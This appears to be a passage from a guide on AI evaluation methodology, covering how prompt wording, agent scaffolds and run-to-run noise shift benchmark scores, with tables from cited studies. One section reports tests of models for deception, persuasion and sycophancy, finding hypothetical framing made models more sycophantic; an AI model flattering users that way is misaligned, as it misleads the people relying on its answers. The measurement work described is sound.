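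The new paragraph told the models what "segment" and "mitigate" meant, which they had previously had to guess, so it changed the task, and the result shouldn't be counted as sensitivity to wording. The original prompt left out necessary information, like the Terminal-Bench tasks that never said where to save the script. The exact scores are uncertain because the researchers assigned the correct answers themselves, with help from Opus 4.8, which was also one of the models tested. Opus 4.8 also scored 68% in one session and 80% in another under what should have been identical conditions. But the three commercial models gained 24 to 34 points, which is more than that difference, and anyone who had read only the first set of scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which models could do the task.

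### Questions about opinions, honesty and flattery

Some evals test what a model values, or how it behaves when honesty is inconvenient. These have no answer key, so they might be more sensitive to wording than factual questions are. Kamal and colleagues compared three sets of factual questions with three sets of opinion questions, including items from the World Values Survey. For each question and each kind of change, they measured how often the model gave its most common answer. The average was 85% for factual questions and 79% for opinion questions.

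The gap depended almost entirely on how the prompt presented the options. Replacing words with synonyms gave 94% for facts and 93% for opinions. Changing the format gave 87% and 74%, and changing the order of the options gave 49% and 33%. If a model agrees with a political statement when "agree" comes first and disagrees when it comes last, its answers are weak evidence of its political views.

The 49% figure warrants some caution. A model gives its most common answer to a question at least as often as the correct one, so 49% consistency means the models got at most 49% of the reordered factual questions right. That is low for exams on which even small models often score 60% to 90%. The models may have been weak (the paper names only their families), or the comparison may sometimes have counted an answer as changed because its letter had moved. The format changes also produced a clear gap,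 so the conclusion that opinions are less stable doesn't depend on this figure alone.

There is much less evidence about alignment evals, which test for behaviour such as deception. In 2026, a group on an AI safety training course spent five days testing 14 models on honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used GPT-4o-mini to produce 26 variations of each prompt, from typos to changes of tone, and LLM judges to score the replies. They expected larger models to be more consistent and deeper changes to the prompt to have bigger effects, but found no clear sign of either.

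One variation, framing the request as hypothetical, consistently made models more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones, though a few old Llama models accounted for much of that pattern. On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt also changed nearly every model's score more than repeating the same prompt did.

The experiment started from only seven prompts, two or three per eval, and ran each variation four times. Many scores were already close to the top or bottom of the scale. With 26 variations on three evals, about four results would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Rewording a question as a hypothetical arguably changes the question, so a model that answers it differently isn't necessarily inconsistent. The experiment is a reason to try several wordings before calling a model honest or dishonest, but it can't measure how much the wording matters.

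### The customer's words and the developer's prompt

Most of these studies treat all rewording alike, but in a product the user and the developers write different parts of the prompt. Rosa words her message however she likes, while the shop's developers can test twenty versions of the system prompt and ship the best one.

The product has to handle Rosa's wording. If she types "refudn" and the agent turns her away, the eval should fail. The losses from typos in *Brittlebench* are failures of this kind, and a better grader should still record them. A team can test for them by adding several versions of the same request to its data, with the same expected result.

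The published experiments can't be used to estimate how often this would happen with real customers, because programs inserted the typos and language models wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that a paraphrase by GPT-4o may even make a question easier, by turning it into the standard language that models handle best. Real customers leave out the order number, complain about the courier in the same sentence, or switch languages halfway through, and their messages don't include multiple-choice options. This is another reason to build tasks from real support messages.

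The developers' own prompt needs a different kind of test. Rosa isn't affected if the agent would do badly with a prompt the shop has never used. The developers mostly control the separator between examples, the padding and the layout of the instructions, so they can choose what works with their model and rerun the eval when they change the prompt or the model. It's easy to forget to rerun it after changing the model, but Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suits one model may not suit another. A new model that does worse with the old model's prompt may therefore only need a new prompt.

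People who compare models on public exams can't decide which is better this way, because the exam's prompt isn't part of any product. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible formats instead of a single number. If two models' ranges overlap, the exam hasn't established which is better, but a company can still test which works better with its own prompt and customers' messages.

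## Experiments that change the agent's scaffold

Replacing an agent's scaffold can change nearly everything about a run besides the wording of the prompt, including which tools the model has, which of its earlier steps it can still see, whether it gets a second try after an error, and when it has to stop. Several research groups have measured the effect by running the same models on the same tasks in different scaffolds. Their results range from a 28-point gap between scaffolds for a single model to almost no effect.

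### What a scaffold swap changes

In their survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) divide a scaffold into six parts. For an agent like the shop's refund agent, they would be roughly these:

- **Observation:** what the model sees of the shop's systems, such as a full order record or only its status.
- **Context:** which earlier messages and results stay in the prompt as a conversation gets longer.
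- **Control:** the loop that determines whether the model plans first, tries again or stops.
- **Action:** the tools, and the form in which the model has to call them.
- **State:** notes and files that the agent keeps between steps.
- **Verification:** checks on the model's work, and limits on what it may do.

A swap usually changes several of these at once, so it is rarely clear which one caused a difference in scores. The cause can be as small as how the scaffold handles a badly formed tool call. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found that one of the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench ends the whole trial after such an error, while another tolerates it. A model that occasionally leaves out a bracket will therefore score much lower in the stricter scaffold, even if it understands the task perfectly well.

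A scaffold can also do the model's work. The same researchers had built a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records, page by page, from a server that sometimes fails or sends duplicates. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result without help from the model. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. In a later test on one task, seven models submitted identical data. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues had the models handle retries, duplicates and submission themselves, four of the seven still got every record right, but GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other two scored 0.

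The original scaffold is the better choice for a company that just wants the trade data, because it makes even a weak model reliable. It follows Panayotov's advice to put whatever must always hold in ordinary code. But it is useless for comparing models, because their abilities hardly affect the result.

### Up to 28 points on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most careful of the studies that found large effects. Starace registered the predictions and the analysis before collecting data. GAIA is a set of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. The study used 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones. Each of five models was to attempt every question three times with each of three scaffolds, for a planned total of 6,255 runs.

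The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between thinking and using tools. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model plays three roles. The planner writes a plan, the actor carries it out, and the rater reviews the answer and can send it back. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without any tools and then follows it, with no review.

The table gives accuracy on the harder questions, excluding runs that hit an error in the connection to Anthropic's models. The figures in brackets count those runs as wrong answers.

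| | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% (70%) | 82% (66%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% (62%) | 71% (60%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% (43%) | 24% (22%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The 28-point gap between Opus's 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater excludes the runs that hit the error, which were 43 of its 258 planner-actor-rater runs and none of its ReAct runs. Counting those 43 runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, which is the right figure if they would all have failed without the error. If they would all have succeeded, the gap would be 31 points. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points, because the error tended to occur after the scaffold had dropped earlier steps from the context. That happens in long runs, which are more likely to involve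 difficult questions.

Different tools may also account for part of the gap. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to steer from page to page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges this and treats the comparison between the two planning scaffolds as free of this problem, because their tools were identical. Between those two scaffolds, Opus's scores differ by only 1 to 4 points, but Haiku scores at least 20 points higher with the planner-actor-rater and Gemini scores 11 points lower. So the way a scaffold organises the work can change scores greatly even when the tools stay the same, and the same change may help one model and hurt another.

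Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder ones they were 26, 22 and 28. (All six figures leave out the runs with errors.)

When runs with errors are left out, each scaffold also has a different winner: GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus with the planner-actor-rater, and Gemini with the planner-then-executor. Opus's lead is uncertain because its 95% interval (76% to 91%) overlaps with GPT-5.5's (70% to 85%). But someone who saw only one scaffold's results would have no reason to suspect that another scaffold might produce a different winner.

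### Scaffolds adapted to one model

AI companies also build scaffolds for their own models. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, ran six models on ten long scenarios, such as developing a board game in several stages. They used their own scaffold and the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to developers. These are the average scores for three of the models, out of 100:

| | AgencyBench's scaffold | Anthropic's scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
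|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |

Opus gained 20.5 points in the scaffold made by Anthropic, its developer, going from 7 points behind GPT-5.2 to 18 points ahead. Li and colleagues describe this as a home-field advantage. The evidence that models generally do better in their developer's scaffold is weak, because GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in its own developer's scaffold and the comparison covers just ten scenarios, without error bars. Two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, also gained 9 to 11 points in Anthropic's scaffold. Li and colleagues suggest that these models' developers may have trained them to work with it.

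### Fifteen tasks on τ-bench

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in all four of τ-bench's scaffolds, on 15 of its retail customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's average reward fell from 0.667 in the best scaffold to 0.400 in the worst, a difference of four tasks. The models' ranking also changed, with GPT-4o tying with Sonnet in one scaffold and coming last in another.

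They then repeated one of the twelve combinations with identical settings, and Sonnet's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks changed from failure to success by chance. Chance alone can therefore produce a difference half as large as the largest gap between scaffolds, and none of the differences they tested between a model's best and worst scaffold was statistically significant. The best sign of a real effect is that the ReAct scaffold came last for all three models, but this is weak evidence. If the four scaffolds were equally good, the same one would still come last all three times about one time in 16.

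### Almost no effect on SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan, Da and colleagues found the opposite in a much larger experiment, published in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* in October 2026. SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a benchmark that gives agents problems to fix in real software projects and checks each fix with tests that the agent can't see. The researchers ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds, trying every combination once on each of the 642 tasks, for a total of 5,778 runs. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit.

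| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded. The model explained 2.7% and the choice of task 32%, and nearly all the rest was variation from run to run. The performance of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 changed little between scaffolds, but Inkling did 6 to 8 points worse in Pi than in the other two scaffolds.

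Costs differed more between scaffolds than scores did. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. An eval that recorded only success would therefore miss the scaffold's main effect on Kimi K3, which was to change the number of tokens a company would pay for.

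A few failures came from a mismatch between scaffold and grader. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt part of a project using a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript code, from the one the grader used, and the grader crashed. Some of these runs may have been wrongly marked as failures, since the agent's fix could have been correct. In most of these experiments, however, the score gaps reflect differences in what the agent delivered, because the graders checked answers, database records or working code. When a score drops after a scaffold swap, it usually makes sense to look at the agent before editing the eval.

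### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers report the effect, because a share of variance sounds much smaller than a gap in scores. Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks in one scaffold and 80% in another. Its overall success rate is 85%, so the variance of its results is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Each scaffold's success rate is 5 points from that average, so the difference between scaffolds contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, or about 2% of the variance. A 2% share of variance can therefore correspond to a 10-point gap in scores, which would matter to anyone choosing a scaffold.

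Whether the model or the scaffold appears to matter more also depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 twice each on 100 coding tasks, in three scaffolds of their own. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in the prompt and didn't retry failed tools. The improved one shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed ones. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier step after a mistake. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold changed them by at most 5. On average, the variance between scaffolds was almost eight times the variance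 between models.

That ratio is partly due to the design. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from poor to good. Dan and colleagues instead used three scaffolds that developers already use and included one clearly weaker model. When the calculation behind the 90% and 80% above is applied to Zhang, Xu and colleagues' scores, scaffolds account for about 0.7% of the variance, close to the 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Models account for about 0.02%, compared with 2.7%. The two papers' results on scaffolds therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

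Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those six swaps depend on a lead of half a point, or one run in 200.

Limits on steps, time or tokens can make a less efficient scaffold score lower. In the study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, agents had to finish within 50 steps, and in transcripts from the minimal scaffold, the agent often produces a plausible fix and then runs out of steps. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes, any number of steps and a very long context, so an inefficient scaffold could still succeed, though it would cost more. A limit of two million tokens per task would probably have lowered Kimi K3's score much more in mini-swe-agent than in Pi.

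The type of task matters as well. A coding agent can do most of its work through a command line, whatever other tools it has, so mini-swe-agent and OpenCode may differ less in practice than their tool lists do. The web browser and the search tool in the GAIA study are less interchangeable.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also had little room to improve, since they already solved about 96% of the tasks. But this can't be the whole explanation. On 51 hard tasks picked out by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, and Inkling solved between 21 and 32.

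Inkling's results suggest that weaker models need more help from the scaffold, and *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The paper presents a scaffold for small models that run on a laptop. It checks whether the promised files exist and doesn't let the model finish if they don't. Over 288 runs with four models, it averaged 0.886 out of 1, against 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405 for three other scaffolds. With the smallest model, it scored 0.821 and the best of the others scored 0.271. Many of the failures weren't wrong answers; in 21 of 72 runs with one of the other scaffolds, for example, the model never used a tool.

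Wang and Huang were testing their own product on their own tasks, and they describe the rival scaffolds as designed for large models in the cloud. In a better-controlled experiment, they switched off five of Mingbird's six completion checks on 18 tasks that had played no part in its design. The score fell by 0.152, with a 95% interval from 0.064 to 0.246. Scaffolds can matter for strong models too, as the results of Claude Opus on GAIA and in AgencyBench show. A strong model may do well in any reasonable scaffold on one kind of task, such as fixing problems in existing software, and still score much lower on others where the scaffold lacks something the model needs.

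Changing the scaffold may affect safety evals differently. *Safety under Scaffolding* (David Gringras, 2026), cited by Starace, compared six models in four configurations over 62,808 trials. It found that the scaffold had only small effects on measured safety when the evaluation's format stayed the same.

### Which scaffold should an eval use?

These experiments support three different policies, and each of them suits a different purpose.

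An evaluator can run every model in one fixed scaffold and publish the scaffold's details. This makes models easier to compare, because the scaffold can't give one of them better tools or more time. It is also cheap, and other people can repeat the test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, runs models in shared scaffolds on nine benchmarks. But a shared scaffold may still favor one model. GPT-5.2 scores higher than Opus in AgencyBench's own scaffold, while Opus scores far higher than GPT-5.2 in Anthropic's. A fixed scaffold can also become outdated as models change. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept fixed scaffolds, but also recommend the alternative of running at least two models in at least two scaffolds and reporting how often the ranking changes. Using two scaffolds doubles the number of runs for each model, but it can reveal that a ranking depends on the scaffold.

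Disclosing the scaffold makes sense under any policy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a card that lists the agent's time and step limits, tools, context handling, retry rules, logs, output checks and permissions. A company may not want to reveal how its product works, but it can fill in most of these entries without publishing code. Disclosure doesn't make two scores comparable, though. Dan and colleagues report every score with the model, its reasoning effort and its scaffold. In their main results, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code and Kimi K3 scores 97.5% in mini-swe-agent. Readers can see that the scaffolds differ, but can't tell how much of the 1.9-point gap comes from that difference.

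The second policy is to use the best scaffold anyone can find for each model. Researchers call this elicitation, meaning the effort to bring out everything a model can do. This is the right approach when underestimating the model would be dangerous. If a safety team wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, a low score in a poor scaffold doesn't show that it couldn't, since an attacker may build a better one. The difference in scores can be large. Starace cites work in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33% to 62% on a coding benchmark.

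Tuning a scaffold mainly takes engineers' time, and evaluators rarely divide that time equally among models. According to Starace, METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others. METR treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds. Picking the best of several scaffolds can also raise a model's score through luck. If four scaffolds each give a model a 60% chance of passing each task, the best of them will score about 73% on average over 15 tasks, even though they are equally good. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

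The best scaffold for a company testing its own product is the one its users will have. Suppose a company runs Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's scaffold and is considering GPT-5.2. In AgencyBench's own scaffold, GPT-5.2 scores higher, 57.4 to 50.8. But in Anthropic's scaffold, switching to GPT-5.2 would lower the company's score from 71.3 to 53.5, and moving to OpenAI's scaffold as well would bring it up to only 58.7. These scores come from ten scenarios, but the company could make the same comparison with its own tasks.

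Such a result applies only to that product and may not hold after the next update. If the company changes the model and the scaffold together, the result also doesn't show which change caused the difference. Running the new model in the old scaffold, and the old model in the new one, would separate the two effects, provided both combinations work.

The eval must also work with every scaffold being tested. GAIA could be used to compare all three of Starace's scaffolds because its grader checked only the final answer. A grader that required the agent to open a web browser would have failed every run in two of those scaffolds.

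## Statistical analyses of how much of a score belongs to the setup

A score that shifts after a change of prompt, model or scaffold may have shifted by chance. Estimating how much of a score is due to the setup therefore requires knowing how much the score varies when the setup stays the same.

### How far a pass rate moves by chance

The usual measure of sampling error in a score is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured pass rate and the one an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give. For n independent tasks and a pass rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The true rate lies within about two standard errors 95% of the time, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate from 72% to 88%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues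 compared scaffolds on 15 τ-bench tasks, a score of 73% had a standard error of 11 points.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The same thing happens when a team rewords each of ten customer requests ten ways. If the ten versions of a request always pass or fail together, the team has 10 independent tasks instead of 100, and its standard error is nearly 13 points instead of 4.

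*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separately measures two sources of chance variation in a score, the choice of tasks and the agent's behaviour on them. Repeated trials reduce only the variation in the agent's behaviour. Miller works through a case where the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks. Two trials per task then cut the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by a third and four trials cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks takes the same number of runs as two trials each but cuts the variance by half, so adding tasks is better than repeating them if somebody has time to write new ones.

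If developers use a regression suite only to check whether the agent still handles the tasks in it, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and they need repeated trials of those same tasks.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that an agent's scores varied just as much when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, was set to zero. The paper tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts at individual problems. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even at zero temperature, servers round and group their calculations differently from one run to the next, and the runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text. Zero temperature can also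 change the performance being measured. DeepSWE-preview solved 31% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20% at zero.

Small improvements therefore take many runs to confirm. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which cites this experiment, detecting a 2-point gain needs about 9 runs of the whole benchmark and a 1-point gain about 36.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

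Suppose the shop's old agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 72. If each agent were tested on a different set of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 6 points, and an 8-point drop could easily be due to chance.

If both agents attempted the same 100 tasks, the developers can compare them task by task. Perhaps the new agent failed 8 tasks that the old one passed, and passed none that the old one failed. If gains and losses were equally likely, all eight changes would go the same way less than 1% of the time, so this is good evidence that the new agent is worse. If it instead lost 18 tasks and gained 10, the scores would still be 80 and 72, but the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points and the evidence would be weak. The developers need the result for each task to tell these cases apart.

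Wang reports how large a score difference must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The threshold is about 11 points when the models are tested on separate sets of problems, 8 points when they are tested on the same problems, and between 2 and 4 points when their results are also averaged over many trials.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

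Two measures, pass@k and pass^k, show whether an agent is consistent, which an average pass rate does not. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to work every time. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test five proposed fixes and keep one that works. Pass^k suits a refund agent, because Rosa and the other customers each send their request only once. The engineer at Imprint considered passing any eval that succeeds once in three tries, which amounts to grading by pass@3.

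A team can't calculate pass@5 or pass^5 from the average score over a whole suite. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every problem, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured pass@5 was 52.9% and the measured pass^5 was 15.5%. The agent evidently solves some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever, so a team has to calculate both measures for each task and then average them across tasks.

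### Which differences count as signal

All of this covers only chance variation under one setup. It leaves out variation from the prompt, the judge and the scaffold, which the team chose once and could have chosen differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that held for the 4 points above, the real figure would be about 7 to 10 points.

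Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people, is a way to measure these other sources of variation. For example, students might write essays on several topics, with several examiners marking them. A harsh examiner lowers everybody's marks without affecting the ranking, but an examiner who loves long sentences changes the ranking because some students gain more than others. Researchers use the theory to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from each source, and then how well the ranking would hold with new topics and examiners.

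Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this to AI agents, with models as the students, tasks as the topics and scaffolds as the examiners. Their formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models is, in simplified notation:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

- **M** is the variance between models, meaning how much they differ after averaging over tasks and scaffolds.
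- **T** is the model–task interaction, which is large if particular models do unusually well or badly on particular tasks.
- **S** is the model–scaffold interaction, which is large if particular models suit particular scaffolds, as Claude Opus 4.5 suited Anthropic's.
- **E** is everything left over, including luck in a single run.
- **t** and **s** are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds.

The result lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means the ranking would be the same with any similar tasks and scaffolds. A scaffold that adds five points to every model doesn't affect the result because, like the harsh examiner, it leaves the ranking unchanged.

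Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × s) but doesn't change S/s, so reliability can't exceed M / (M + S/s), however many tasks are used. With hypothetical values of 1 for M and 0.5 for S, the maximum reliability is 0.67 (1/1.5) with one scaffold, 0.80 (1/1.25) with two, and 0.91 (1/1.1) with five.

The ceiling also matters at ordinary sample sizes. If we add invented values of 1 for T and 3.3 for E, 50 tasks in one scaffold give a reliability of 0.63, and 500 tasks raise it only to 0.66. Splitting 50 runs per model into 25 tasks in each of two scaffolds gives 0.74, with a tenth as many runs as the 500 tasks require.

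### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reanalysed

Hardy and colleagues used results from 22 benchmarks. Their main estimates come from 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds. They used the other 13 benchmarks only to check a projection about pooling benchmarks. The table shows the reliability of rankings on five of the nine leaderboard benchmarks.

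| | Model–scaffold systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Across all nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying models from the same runs. A good match between a model and its scaffold is part of what the buyer of a system pays for, but it is a source of error when comparing the models themselves. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 (on τ-bench Airline), and by almost nothing on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites.

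Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree between two scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval for agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577. On some benchmarks, few models ran in more than one scaffold. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 24 models and two scaffolds but only 26 combinations of them, so only two models ran in both. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of 13 models did. With so little overlap, the estimated interaction between models and scaffolds depends heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model. The general result that systems are easier to rank than models is much more reliable than the figure for any one benchmark.

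A similar analysis in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how imprecise such estimates can be. With five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, it estimates reliability at 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879 that covers most of the possible range.

A good benchmark can also have low reliability. Kitchen scales that are accurate to 10 grams can rank a grape, an apple and a melon, but not three nearly identical apples. If the leading models are close together, M is small and reliability falls, even though the tasks are just as good.

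For the same reason, the high figures for systems are weak evidence that a company's own regression evals are reliable. The leaderboard's systems range from poor to excellent, while this week's version of a support agent may differ from last week's by a point or two. An eval that ranks the leaderboard almost perfectly can still miss that difference.

Suppose the shop sets a pass mark and releases a version only if it passes 90% of tasks. A harder set of tasks or a stricter grader lowers every version's score and blocks a release that is no worse than the last one, even though the ranking of versions hasn't changed. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that their reliability was close to zero on several. A team with a pass mark should rerun the old version whenever it changes the tasks or the grader, so that it can compare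 both versions under the same setup.

### Are shortened benchmarks less stable?

Full benchmarks are expensive, so evaluators sometimes keep only the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) argues that this method keeps the questions whose results depend most on the setup.

Parupudi gave 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options, and in each the model wrote its answer and a program read it. The other two left out the list of options and took whichever answer text the model gave the highest probability. A question counts as fragile for a model that gets it right in some configurations and wrong in others. A question discriminates well if the models that get it right are mostly the ones with high overall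 scores.

More discriminating questions tended to be more fragile, with a correlation of 0.28. The 100 most discriminating questions were fragile for 96% of the models on average, compared with 85% for all the questions. Parupudi also counted the models that came first in at least one configuration. There were 4 on the full set, an average of 5.1 on random sets of 100 questions, and 5.7 on sets of 100 chosen for discrimination.

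So most of the extra instability came from having fewer questions, whichever ones they were. Choosing them for discrimination added about half a winner.

One would also expect some of the 0.28 correlation from difficulty alone. A question that every model always gets right, or that every model always gets wrong, can't separate the models and can't be fragile. Questions of middling difficulty can be both discriminating and fragile. Parupudi answers that fragile questions aren't just the hard ones, because a question that a model fails in all 26 configurations counts as stable. That is true, but it doesn't address questions of middling difficulty. A better test would compare discriminating and non-discriminating questions of equal difficulty.

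Some of the fragility probably came from the program that read the answers, as it did in the study where Hua and colleagues replaced rigid matching with an LLM judge. The models could write at most eight tokens, and the program marked any answer it couldn't read as wrong. For lettered options, it converted the reply to capitals and looked for a single letter from A to D, so it could mistake the word "a" for option A. On the same questions, the highest score by any model was about 89% with plain lettered options and 63% with numbered ones. A difference in chemistry knowledge seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work.

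The paper claims that fragile questions account for 96% of the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This is almost true by definition, because two models can differ on a stable question only if one is right all 26 times and the other is wrong all 26 times, which will be rare for models of similar strength.

The configuration can decide which model comes first. Gemma4-31b came first in all six orders of the plain lettered options, by at least 158 questions, and qwen3-14b came first in all six orders of the numbered options, by at least 91. These margins are too large to be explained by chance, though the grader may account for part of them.

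Results for agent benchmarks are more encouraging. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that had a pass rate of 30% to 70% in earlier attempts. Across eight benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. With the best selection method in each test, rankings on the shortened benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full rankings, including in tests on scaffolds that had not been used to choose the tasks. Even in the worst of these tests, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the same order as on the full benchmark. The shortened benchmarks were much less accurate at predicting the agents' actual scores.

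This conflicts with Parupudi less than it seems to. Ndzomga ranks whole systems, which Hardy and colleagues found to be the easy case, and compares the short benchmark with the full one on the same runs. If the full ranking depends on the setup, the short one will too. A shortened benchmark may well be good enough for ranking systems, but a team that plans to rely on one should first check whether the conclusion holds under a second reasonable configuration.

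### Choosing what to vary

These analyses all lead to the same practical advice to decide what claim a score has to support before spending money on the evaluation, and then to vary the conditions that the claim is meant to cover.

| Claim | Hold fixed | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| The new release still handles the cases the old one handled | Tasks and grader | Repeated trials |
| The agent handles refund requests well | The product as customers get it | Requests, customers and trials |
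| Model A is a better basis for support agents than model B | Grader, time and spending limits | Scaffolds, requests and trials |
| Model A is better than model B at agent work in general | Rules for running and grading | Benchmarks, scaffolds and tasks |

For the broadest claim, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. The quality of the benchmarks also matters, since removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered reliability more than removing any other benchmark.

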